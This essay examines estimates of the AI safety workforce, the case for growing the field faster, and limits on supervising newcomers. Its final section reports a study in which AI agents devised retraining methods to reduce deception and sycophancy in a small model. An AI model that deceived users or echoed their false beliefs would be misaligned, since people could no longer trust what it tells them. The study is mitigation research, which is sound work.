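# How many people work on AI safety, and how fast the field should grow

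## The 2022 and 2025 estimates and how far to trust them

AI safety, in the narrow sense, is work to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or another catastrophe on that scale. Machine learning researchers, policy analysts, campaigners and others do this work at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. The term excludes work on self-driving cars or biased hiring software. The size of the field matters mainly because of the argument that one extra person usually adds more to a problem when fewer people work on it, since the first people to take it up can pick the most useful things to do. Qureshi (2026) made this argument in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and compared the size of the field with that of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000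 to 4,000 employees.

Nobody keeps a register of the field. The standard figures come from two posts by Stephen McAleese on the online forum LessWrong. The first, in 2022, estimated that about 400 people worked in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimated about 1,100. Both totals rest on his own guesses about dozens of organisations, as he acknowledges.

### How McAleese counted

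He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spent half their week on AI safety counted as one. He split the field into technical and non-technical work. Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves, or on the theory of aligning them with what people want. Non-technical AI safety covers governance, policy, advocacy and work that supports the field. In 2022 he called everyone in both groups a "researcher", including engineers and analysts.

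McAleese listed organisations, guessed the FTEs at each, and added them up. For the 2022 guesses he trusted staff pages most, then people he could ask at the organisation, then the author lists on its publications, and LinkedIn least. In 2025 he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and described the number he settled on as an intuitive guess.

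The 2022 list gave 277 technical FTEs, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 non-technical FTEs, with a range of 41 to 203. McAleese rounded these up to 300 and 100. The largest technical row was "Other", which covered 80 independent researchers, graduate students and trainees whom he found by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. He gave each row a low and a high figure, and the 99 and the 558 are the sums of all the lows and all the highs. The true total would be at either end only if nearly every guess were wrong in the same direction, so the range is too wide for the listed organisations. It also doesn't account for organisations missing from the list, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

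He had no figures for earlier years, so to estimate a growth rate he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. He added up the results for each year and fitted an exponential curve, which rose by 28% a year. The post's projections from this curve are inconsistent. In one passage the number of technical researchers grows from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires growth of about 31% a year. In the conclusions it grows from 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only 16%. Part of the discrepancy arises because the fitted curve gave roughly 200 for 2022, well below the 277 people he had counted.

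For 2025 McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. Ryan Kidd helped with the list. He is co-executive director of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with senior researchers, and a leading advocate of faster growth. The largest technical counts were 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at the evaluation group METR, and 30 each at Google DeepMind and the hackathon organiser Apart Research. Some of these numbers are unreliable. For example, the first version listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, until a reader noticed.

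The 2022 curve projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20% below the 2025 estimate. If McAleese had applied his 28% annual growth rate to the 277 people he counted in 2022, he would have projected about 580, which is very close. The match is probably partly luck, because the two lists do not cover the same organisations.

### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese's fitted growth rates for 2010 to 2025 are 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations, and about 30% for both non-technical FTEs and non-technical organisations. Comparing his 2022 and 2025 totals gives higher rates: 26% a year for technical FTEs (300 to 600), 71% for non-technical FTEs (100 to 500), and 40% for the two combined (400 to 1,100). Reconstructing the 2022 figures from the 2025 list, by leaving out organisations that did not exist in 2022 and adding back those that have since closed, gives the lowest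 rates of the three methods.

| Basis of the yearly growth rate | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounded headcounts, 2022 and 2025 | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| McAleese's fitted models, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | about 30% | none given |
| 2025 list only, 2022 to 2025 | 16% | 18% | 17% |

The main reason for the gap is a change in the model. In 2025 McAleese dropped the assumption of straight-line growth and gave every organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so the total grows only when new organisations are founded. For example, under the old model, an organisation that opened in 2015 and has 10 people in 2025 gained about one person a year, so it had around seven in 2022 and has grown by some 12% a year since. Under the new model it has had 10 people since 2015, even if it really had only three in 2022.

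This overstates the number of researchers in the early years. In the model, for instance, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. McAleese's figure for the whole field in 2015 was about 50, but a reader who had been around then guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overstating the early numbers lowers the estimated growth rate, so 21% is probably an underestimate. The fit also covers the whole period from 2010, including a decade of slow growth, whereas the comparison of headcounts covers only the last three years.

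The 30% growth rate for non-technical work can only be some kind of average over the period, and it is no guide to next year. McAleese found that a straight line fitted those data well, and under linear growth the percentage rate falls as the field gets larger. A field that adds 50 people a year grows by 50% when it has 100 people and by 10% when it has 500.

The headcount comparison errs in the other direction, because the 2025 list includes existing organisations that the 2022 list left out. McAleese's non-technical table adds up to 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the total in his text. About 195 of them are at organisations that started in 2023 or later, such as the European AI Office. Another 166 are at twelve organisations that were also on the 2022 list, up from 76 then. The remaining 130 or so are at organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on his list, such as the Ada Lovelace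 Institute and the AI Now Institute. Adding these to the 2022 count at their 2025 size raises it from 86 to about 215 and lowers the growth rate to around 32% a year. That rate is too low, since some of those groups must have grown, but 71% looks far too high.

The same exercise gives a less clear result for technical work. Some 240 of the 604 FTEs are at organisations that started in 2023 or later. About 150 are at groups that existed in 2022 but had no row of their own in that year's list, though its "Other" row would have included a few of their people. The 2025 list has no "Other" row and names only two individuals, so it misses most independent researchers, which lowers the estimated growth rate. A rate between 20% and 30% is a reasonable guess for technical work, and these data don't support a much more precise estimate.

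One reader thought the latest data points looked like the top of an S-curve, with growth levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data did not include organisations still to be founded in 2025.

### Who is missing and who should not be there

In comments under the two posts, readers pointed out most of the estimates' weak points, and McAleese conceded many of them. The small figures for the AI companies surprised readers most. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese explained that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He accepted that his figures might be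 too low because the companies were growing fast, and that his total might leave out many staff who work on safety some of the time.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI made a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do such work in departments that don't use the label. McAleese agreed, and said he might add an "other" category. Someone outside these organisations who spends half the week testing language models and the other half on new alignment methods adds nothing to his figure, though an FTE count should in principle include half of that person. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety, and estimated that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had listed 10. In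 2022 McAleese had listed 25, because he counted its graduate students and interns as researchers. Such large differences for one well-known group suggest that the whole list is imprecise.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, and in 2025 he put it at over 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing a lot of people now, and the true figure might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese called this a good observation but gave two explanations for the revision. He had added organisations, which supports the reader's argument, but he had also switched to the model that gives each organisation its present size in every past year, which raises the old figures even if no new people are found.

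The two lists allow a rough check on this. The technical groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list have about 150 FTEs at their present size, compared with the 277 he counted. Allowing for some overlap with the 80 people under "Other", missing organisations would have made the 2022 count too low by something like 25 to 55%. So the reader's range looks a bit high if missing organisations are the only problem. Company staff and academics without the label would add to the undercount, but the lists can't be used to estimate by how much.

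On the non-technical side, most complaints were that the count was too high. In 2022 a reader checked the first version row by row and argued for about 55 people instead of 93. The reader said that two of the organisations had no full-time research staff and that a third, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, was not focused on AI safety. McAleese deleted the first two and several other rows, but he kept the Washington centre at 10 and added new rows, which brought the total to 86. In 2025 a staff member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the list, estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the risks in question, and suspected that other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute were similar. McAleese said he could lower the figure, but the corrected table still has 25. The non-technical list also has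 gaps. It includes 10 governance staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic.

His technical total is therefore more likely too low than too high. The non-technical total could be wrong in either direction and depends heavily on how much of a broad policy institute's work one counts as AI safety.

### Other headcounts

The closest thing to an independent check on the 2022 figure is Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), written for 80,000 Hours a few months later. Hilton estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. He excluded people still training for the field and counted support roles separately, guessing at another 800 people with enormous uncertainty. The agreement with McAleese's 400 is only partly independent, because Hilton took the geometric mean of three estimates, one of them McAleese's,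 lightly adjusted. The other two were about 350 people, from a database called AI Watch, and about 680, from an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included academic work. Without McAleese's figures, the same averaging gives roughly 460, which is still the same order of magnitude. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought more effort would not change anyone's decisions.

80,000 Hours had moved to a much higher number by 2026. Qureshi's article says the 1,100 may be an undercount, since it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same estimate but cautions that not all of these people work on risks from power-seeking AI. The category is wider than McAleese's and includes, for example,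 the danger that a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours reached the number. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, has said that it commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction. From knowing the organisations, he thinks the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. Todd knows the field well, but this is an impression, and it would be good to see the unpublished estimates.

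There is one rough outside count for the AI companies. Olson (2026), in a March Bloomberg column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also mentions reports of around 200 such staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The summary notes that the count does not define "safety". It may include staff who moderate abusive content as well as alignment researchers, and most of those moderators would not belong in the field McAleese counts.

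Even so, the gap is large. McAleese counts 105 people at the same companies, 85 in technical roles and 20 in governance, with nobody at xAI. Replacing that 105 with 373 would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

McAleese has corrected rows since September 2025 but does not seem to have published a new count, so his 1,100 is also out of date. If the field kept growing at 17 to 40% a year, that figure would have become roughly 1,350 to 1,700 by December 2026. Starting from Olson's company figures raises the upper end to about 2,100. Reaching "a few thousand" requires assuming many more people in universities, in Chinese institutes and at organisations that do not call their work AI safety, and nobody has published a count of those people.

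## The case for growing faster

Much of the case for rapid growth comes from Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the training programme MATS. Programmes like this will get more money if funders agree that the field should expand quickly. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that he took part in MATS's five-person pilot and then helped to run the next round. MATS has since grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. Kidd also helped with McAleese's 2025 list, but this is less of a concern because adding organisations made the field look larger, which does little to support the argument that it is too small.

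### More teams as well as more people

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) listed the claims he thought the question depended on. He argued that research should run in parallel, with many teams trying different things at once, but that this is limited by a shortage of research leads, who can set a research direction and supervise others in it. He thought the best way to produce research leads is to give newcomers a good mentor and a cohort of peers, which is what MATS does.

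He had two main reasons for wanting parallel research. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the existing teams may not have time to finish one line of work, see it fail and start another. Since no approach is proven, he also wanted a range of approaches that would fail for different reasons. Ten independent approaches with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, and twenty give 88%. But if all twenty rest on the same mistaken assumption, the second ten add almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on newcomers bringing new approaches, but Kidd has written elsewhere that most new researchers should work on relatively few directions, usually in a team.

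Kidd thought alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its research managers loses its focus. On this view, the field needs more teams, and each new team needs someone to lead it.

He based his claim that leads were the scarce resource on a handful of cases. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, had shrunk partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, ended a long hiring freeze and hired five people as soon as a particular researcher joined. Few people had founded alignment organisations despite enormous interest. Engineers were fairly easy to train because bootcamps could use ordinary machine learning tutors. An extra lead also makes another project possible, rather than speeding up an existing one as an extra engineer does.

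A lead also needs a view of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how the research would help prevent it. Alignment researchers get little quick feedback on whether their work is useful, some of the work also makes AI more capable, and a new kind of AI system can make a whole agenda obsolete. Someone on each team has to notice when these problems arise. This description of the job seems right to me, but a few cases from one period can't show how severe the shortage was.

 

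For the last step, Kidd argued that a mentor gives quick feedback, steers people away from known mistakes and passes on knowledge that nobody has written down. Fellows might simply copy their mentors, which would defeat the purpose of a varied portfolio. Kidd answered that they should "download, but don't defer", and pointed to MATS fellows who had criticised their own mentors' agendas. Peers help by criticising each other's proposals and by pairing theorists with experimenters. These arguments are plausible, but Kidd did not compare fellows with people who learned through a PhD or a company job, so he had not shown that mentorship plus a cohort was the best method.

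### The call for founders

By November 2025 Kidd was putting more weight on founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he considered making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78% a year. He estimated that "deployed research talent" was growing by 25% a year, which would make it only six times larger in that time. He concluded that training programmes and founders are the main constraints, since each makes room for many other people.

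Kidd blames the shortage partly on culture. The movement grew out of academia and online writing, so it gives more status to original research than to building organisations, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young groups. He also told Into AI Safety that aspiring researchers have a standard path, publishing a good paper and getting a reference from a senior person, but founders have no equivalent. Large funders may offer a new non-profit three to six months of seed money, but its founders need references and early results to get it. He wants more incubators to help founders. Kidd called the post a set of "hot takes" and acknowledged his conflict of interest.

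In the comments, one critic suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd preferred a list that included Redwood, METR, Apollo Research and the governance institute GovAI. Another critic said that a lack of founders could not be what stopped the field from growing, because Anthropic and DeepMind could already absorb many people, though often with bad consequences. This critic also expected many young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of two such startups, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote safety. That comparison is a weak answer to the first critic, since one frontier AI company could easily matter more than all 150 organisations together.

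### How large should the field be?

Early in 2025 Kidd tried to base the growth debate on a calculation. He assumed that aligning transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, is as hard as the Apollo programme, which took 90,000 engineers and scientists nine years, or 810,000 FTE-years. He also assumed that researchers would get help from AI, citing a view he attributed to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that near-term, plausibly safe systems could speed up AI research 30-fold. For the time available, he used researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that less than three years will pass between AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work and AI that can do all of it.

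With these inputs, each person does 90 years' worth of work in three years, and the field needs

810,000 ÷ (30 × 3) = 9,000 people.

That is 15 times McAleese's 600 technical FTEs. Growing that much would take about 14 years at 21% a year and about five years at 70%. It would take 11 years at 28%, the rate that Kidd compared with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in an earlier talk, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*.

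If AI speeds up research 10-fold rather than 30-fold, the field needs three times as many people, or 27,000. It would reach that size in 20 years if it grew 21% a year, and in about seven if it grew 70% a year. Even if the speed-up eventually reaches 30-fold, the average over the three years will be lower. At the start of the period AI does a fifth of the work, so people who do the rest at their old pace become only 25% more productive. If the full speed-up arrives only in the final year, the field needs about 25,000 people.

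Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he liked the spirit of the exercise but found it "a bit too wacky" to be informative. He thought Greenblatt's and Davidson's predictions were inconsistent with each other. He also found it strange to treat the arrival of AI that can do everything as the deadline for solving alignment, and to use Apollo or the Manhattan Project to measure the work required. By his recollection, only about 2,500 scientists and engineers worked at Los Alamos, and most of the people elsewhere in the Manhattan Project were purifying nuclear material.

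McAleese made a more modest comparison in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Using ChatGPT with web search, he estimated that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, 3,000 on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN, 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 2,000 on the ITER fusion experiment. He took this as evidence that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His two extremes were the Apollo program, with 400,000 people of all kinds, and Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone.

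The table puts some of these projects into Kidd's formula to show how much the result depends on the choice of project. It keeps his three years. It counts all 3,000 genome researchers as full-time for 13 years, which is surely an overcount, and all 2,500 people at Los Alamos as full-time for three.

| Project used as the yardstick | FTE-years | Field size, 30-fold speed-up | Field size, 10-fold speed-up | Field size, no speed-up |
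| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 810,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| Human Genome Project | 39,000 | 430 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Los Alamos | 7,500 | 80 | 250 | 2,500 |

The technical field is anywhere from several times too large to hundreds of times too small, depending on the row and column, so the formula can't support a target of 9,000 or any other number. The historical projects are also a biased sample, because people remember the large efforts that worked. Most of them had a much clearer goal, too. Geneticists knew what a sequenced genome would look like, while alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

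Garrett Baker raised a different problem, which is that some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. He argued that a formula without a term for this will always make the field look too small. If sequential work is the constraint, the field might still need many people, but it should accept slower growth to attract better ones. Kidd partly anticipated this in his memo, where a shortage of sequential time was one of his reasons for running teams in parallel. More teams raise the chance that one of them starts with the right approach, but they don't reduce the time needed to complete the steps in sequence.

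In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd suggested that AI labour could compress decades of technical work into a short period. He also noted that a strong camp expects this to fail because, in their view, any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

One reader replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many. This is a better argument for growth than the Apollo calculation because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how hard alignment is. It does assume that the main downside of surplus people is the money spent on them. If newcomers also take up the best researchers' time, growing too fast reduces the amount of good research in the short run, and the difference in harm between the two mistakes is smaller.

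The Manhattan Project may be more useful as a lesson in organisation than for its headcount. *Industrializing a small field*, a post from August 2026, cites it as a good example of how AI safety could turn from a "community" into an "industry". According to the post, Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt was not enough on its own. Institutional apathy held up the early work, and key scientific reports repeatedly stalled. That fits Kidd's call for founders better than his calculation, since stalled reports need people who can get institutions to act.

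### Keeping pace with AI development

Another argument is that AI safety should keep pace with AI development, however hard alignment is. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of people advancing AI capabilities grows by 30 to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's 21% for technical safety. The commenter's evidence was a doubling of machine learning papers every two years, which corresponds to 41% a year, and OpenAI's rise from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, which corresponds to 78%. McAleese's 21% is probably an underestimate, so the two fields as a whole could be growing at similar rates, but the leading companies are growing much faster than safety.

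Kidd estimates that frontier AI companies grow by a factor of two to three each year. If a company doubled every year while the safety field grew by 25% a year, the field would shrink by about three quarters relative to the company in three years. Replying to critics of the founders post, Kidd said he didn't think such company growth was good for the world, but that it was bad for safety talent to fall behind. He said the aim was to lower the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI system safe, at every stage.

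The ratio matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Testers and auditors have more to do when companies release more models, so their numbers should roughly follow the industry's. But a theoretical result about alignment needs proving only once, however many engineers the companies hire. The critic who denied that a lack of founders was limiting the field's growth questioned whether applied safety work at the companies had achieved much, and considered Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, basically as aligned as Anthropic's models. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work had some value, but neither of them offered a measurement. If the critic is right, sending more people to the companies to keep pace with the industry would achieve very little.

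### What short timelines do to the argument

Kidd's first reason for running research in parallel is that time is short, but that also gives newly trained people less time to be useful. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he gave 2033 as a reasonable median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could pass for a human in a two-hour adversarial conversation. He relied mainly on the forecasting site Metaculus, and cited a 20% chance by 2028. He said people should worry most about AGI arriving before 2033, because an earlier arrival would be more dangerous, leaving less time for research and policy.

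Other forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates. Kidd said in January that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had just predicted dates between 2030 and 2032. In the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

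MATS took applications for its summer 2026 programme until mid-January and ran it from June to August. On the same schedule, someone who applies in January 2027 will finish at the end of that August. If the AI Futures Project is right, this person will be looking for a first research job at about the time when AI can do that job, and someone who needs several years to become a research lead will be far too late.

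As a rough example of how this affects the value of training, suppose that training a newcomer takes a year and uses three months of a senior researcher's time, and that the newcomer is then half as productive as the senior researcher. The newcomer makes up for those three months after six months of work, or 18 months from the start. Someone who starts in January 2027 and works until mid-2033 does as much work as a senior researcher would in 33 months, which is 11 times what the training used. If human research stops mattering at the end of 2027, the return is zero. With even odds on the two outcomes, the average return is still more than five times the senior researcher's time.

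So short timelines weaken the case for training by less than one might expect, as long as there is a decent chance that they are wrong. Kidd's concern about early arrival counts against training, because it makes the senior researcher's three months more valuable if time is short. In this example, with even odds, training remains worthwhile unless research time is worth more than ten times as much in the short scenario as in the long one. The result depends much more on how much senior time supervision takes. If the newcomer takes up a full year of it, the average return falls to about 1.4 times the time invested, and giving even modestly more weight to the short scenario eliminates the gain.

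The zero in the short scenario may also be too pessimistic. Kidd's calculation assumes that AI multiplies what each safety researcher can do. If so, trained people become most valuable just as AI becomes powerful, and even a fellow who finishes in August 2027 could contribute a lot. This assumption is plausible if people must still choose the research questions and check the answers. But if AI can replace the best human researchers, the amount of safety research will depend mainly on computing power and on whether anyone can trust the results, and a few thousand more junior researchers would add little. Policy staff and campaigners might still matter in that case, since the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development.

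## Whether the field can supervise and employ more people

If each newcomer takes up a lot of a senior researcher's time, the supply of that time limits how fast the field can grow, however many people apply. This limit is usually called absorptive capacity, which here means the number of newcomers the field can supervise and employ productively in a given period.

### The supervision bottleneck

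A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the supervision gets worse. Once its senior staff reach that point, an organisation hires only people who can work independently from the start, even if it has the money to hire others. Capable people who need a year or two of guidance don't get it, so few of them become supervisors and the shortage of supervisors continues.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each research lead supervises five juniors and one junior in 20 becomes a lead each year. The number of leads then grows by 25% a year, and the number of juniors can't grow faster than that for long. If overloaded leads cut back to two juniors each, growth falls to 10%. Growth of 50% would take ten juniors per lead, or five with twice the promotion rate. The field can exceed these limits only by recruiting leads from elsewhere, such as universities or technology companies.

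The main evidence of something like this comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described many talented juniors and too few people to supervise them. Employers said they relied mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a researcher they trusted, because they couldn't risk a bad hire. Some found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. So part of the problem may be that employers can't recognise the people they want.

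These are impressions from interviews, not statistics. MATS chose the organisations itself and spoke to few people in governance. It also has an interest in concluding that employers depend on fellowships and mentors' references, since it supplies both. MATS also found that the bottleneck didn't apply at some larger organisations, which had the capacity to take on more people but were stopped by internal limits on headcount.

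The interviews updated a 2024 MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues. For that report, the team spoke to 31 people, partly to check the common claim that a lack of research leadership was holding the field back. They found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research insight. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas into new research agendas, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Technical groups with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted Iterators, while technical groups of 10 to 30 most wanted Amplifiers.

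Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. One reader commented that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviews are therefore weak evidence for or against Kidd's claim that the field lacks founders and people who can lead new teams.

If the bottleneck is a shortage of managers, it should be fairly easy to ease. yams and colleagues thought management skills were common outside the field and that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little AI safety background. But a member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that management capacity would probably limit the team's growth, and that the role had been hard to fill because the team wanted an experienced manager who was also enthusiastic about its research. One of the report's authors replied that each manager makes room for five to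 ten more Iterators, and predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if the shortage became severe. Google DeepMind, for example, has separated managing people from leading research.

By late 2025 the complaint was about a shortage of senior researchers, who are much harder to find outside the field. MATS said, when asked, that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up.

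### Trainees and jobs

People who run and study training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 FTEs McAleese counted in 2025, but he counted the workforce at one time, while the forecast covers everyone who finishes a programme during the year, and programmes often last only a few months. Some people complete two or three programmes in a row and may be counted more than once, and others return to their degrees. Some also find work in university departments or as independent researchers, most of whom McAleese left out.

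Even so, the comparison gives a rough idea of the competition. If McAleese's total grows by 17 to 40% a year, it adds 190 to 440 posts, not counting replacements for people who leave. If only half of the 2,000 to 2,500 are separate people looking for full-time work, there would still be at least two of them for every new post. But if the field already has a few thousand people, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it could be adding 1,000 posts a year, which would close most of the gap.

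Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that the selectors either don't find enough good candidates or can't pick them out among thousands of applications.

Employers seem to be short of suitable people for jobs outside research. Staff at talent programmes report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but at most five people who meet the core requirements. These staff were launching a programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the problem. About seven fellowships train people for non-research work, with around 300 places in 2026.

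Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but a head of operations or chief of staff needs both senior experience and some knowledge of AI safety, and candidates tend to have only one. An empty post like this can hold up several research hires. Research managers are also scarce, although they don't have to be outstanding researchers.

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They are so short of time that they leave some promising projects unfunded. Many non-profits depend on grants, so a shortage of grantmakers can also limit the number of jobs for researchers. The shortage may be easing, as Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, tripled its technical safety grantmaking team in about a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten.

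There is much less information about governance. Fifteen to 20 fellowships prepare people for it, and probably several hundred people finish one each year. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. The people MATS interviewed said that technically strong candidates often didn't know how government agencies and legislatures work, and could learn this only by working with those institutions. If so, much of the supervision has to come from officials and congressional offices rather than from senior AI safety researchers.

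### Applications and fast-growing teams

Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, reported that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at the same rate. A few months later he told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS applications were growing by 40% to 70% a year, depending on how one counts, while the field was growing by about 25%. At those rates, the field would about double in three years, while applications would reach 2.7 to 4.9 times their present number. Applications to BlueDot Impact's courses were growing even faster, by a factor of 4.7 a year.

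Applications are a poor measure of how many able people want to join, because one person can apply to many programmes and because advertising attracts more applications. MATS had recently begun to advertise. Kidd thought applications from mentors were growing by about 50% a year. If the number of experienced people volunteering to supervise is growing twice as fast as the field, supervision may be less scarce than employers say. But those who apply may not be good mentors, and guiding a fellow for three months is a smaller commitment than managing an employee.

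Kidd said the gap exists because employers have money and work to be done but find few candidates who are good enough. As a team grows, he said, it mainly considers whether each candidate is worth the extra management and can soon manage others. He also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI were doubling. Managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, he said, and he believed one on the Anthropic team had 18.

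These examples are consistent with the bottleneck argument, even though 18 reports is about two to four times the number that one manager can supervise according to the 2024 estimate. An hour a week with each of 18 people would take nearly half of a 40-hour week. A manager can do that if the reports are experienced and mostly independent, and the bottleneck argument predicts that teams with overstretched managers will hire only such people. Kidd himself gave these flat teams as the reason for the high bar. If a team triples in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its members have been there for less than a year. They may be doing excellent work, but the growth rate isn't evidence of that.

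Where the new people come from also matters. Kidd said a junior engineer at a leading AI company might earn around $350,000, compared with roughly $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR.AI. If Anthropic hires experienced researchers from non-profits, its team grows but the field does not, and the non-profits lose supervisors. Hiring from other parts of the technology industry does enlarge the field. Judging whether these teams have spare capacity would require knowing where their members came from, how soon they worked independently and how many stayed.

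### What AI agents do to the limit

Instead of giving work to juniors, senior researchers can now give some of it to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. According to the people MATS interviewed, experienced engineers get much more out of these tools than junior ones do. They notice and correct badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, while Kidd expected the greatest demand to be for Amplifiers. Employers still wanted Iterators most, but neither forecast is encouraging for someone whose main skill is running experiments.

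Anthropic has a strong reason to use agents. In an earlier 2026 paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that the company had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of an Iterator's job agents can do. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open model to reduce it. The agents scored each method on several benchmarks, or standard tests, and built on one another's results. The leading methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents never saw.

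Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

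The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Another of their comparisons is more relevant to the demand for people. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what they find. That would leave little of the routine experimental work through which juniors have usually learned the job.

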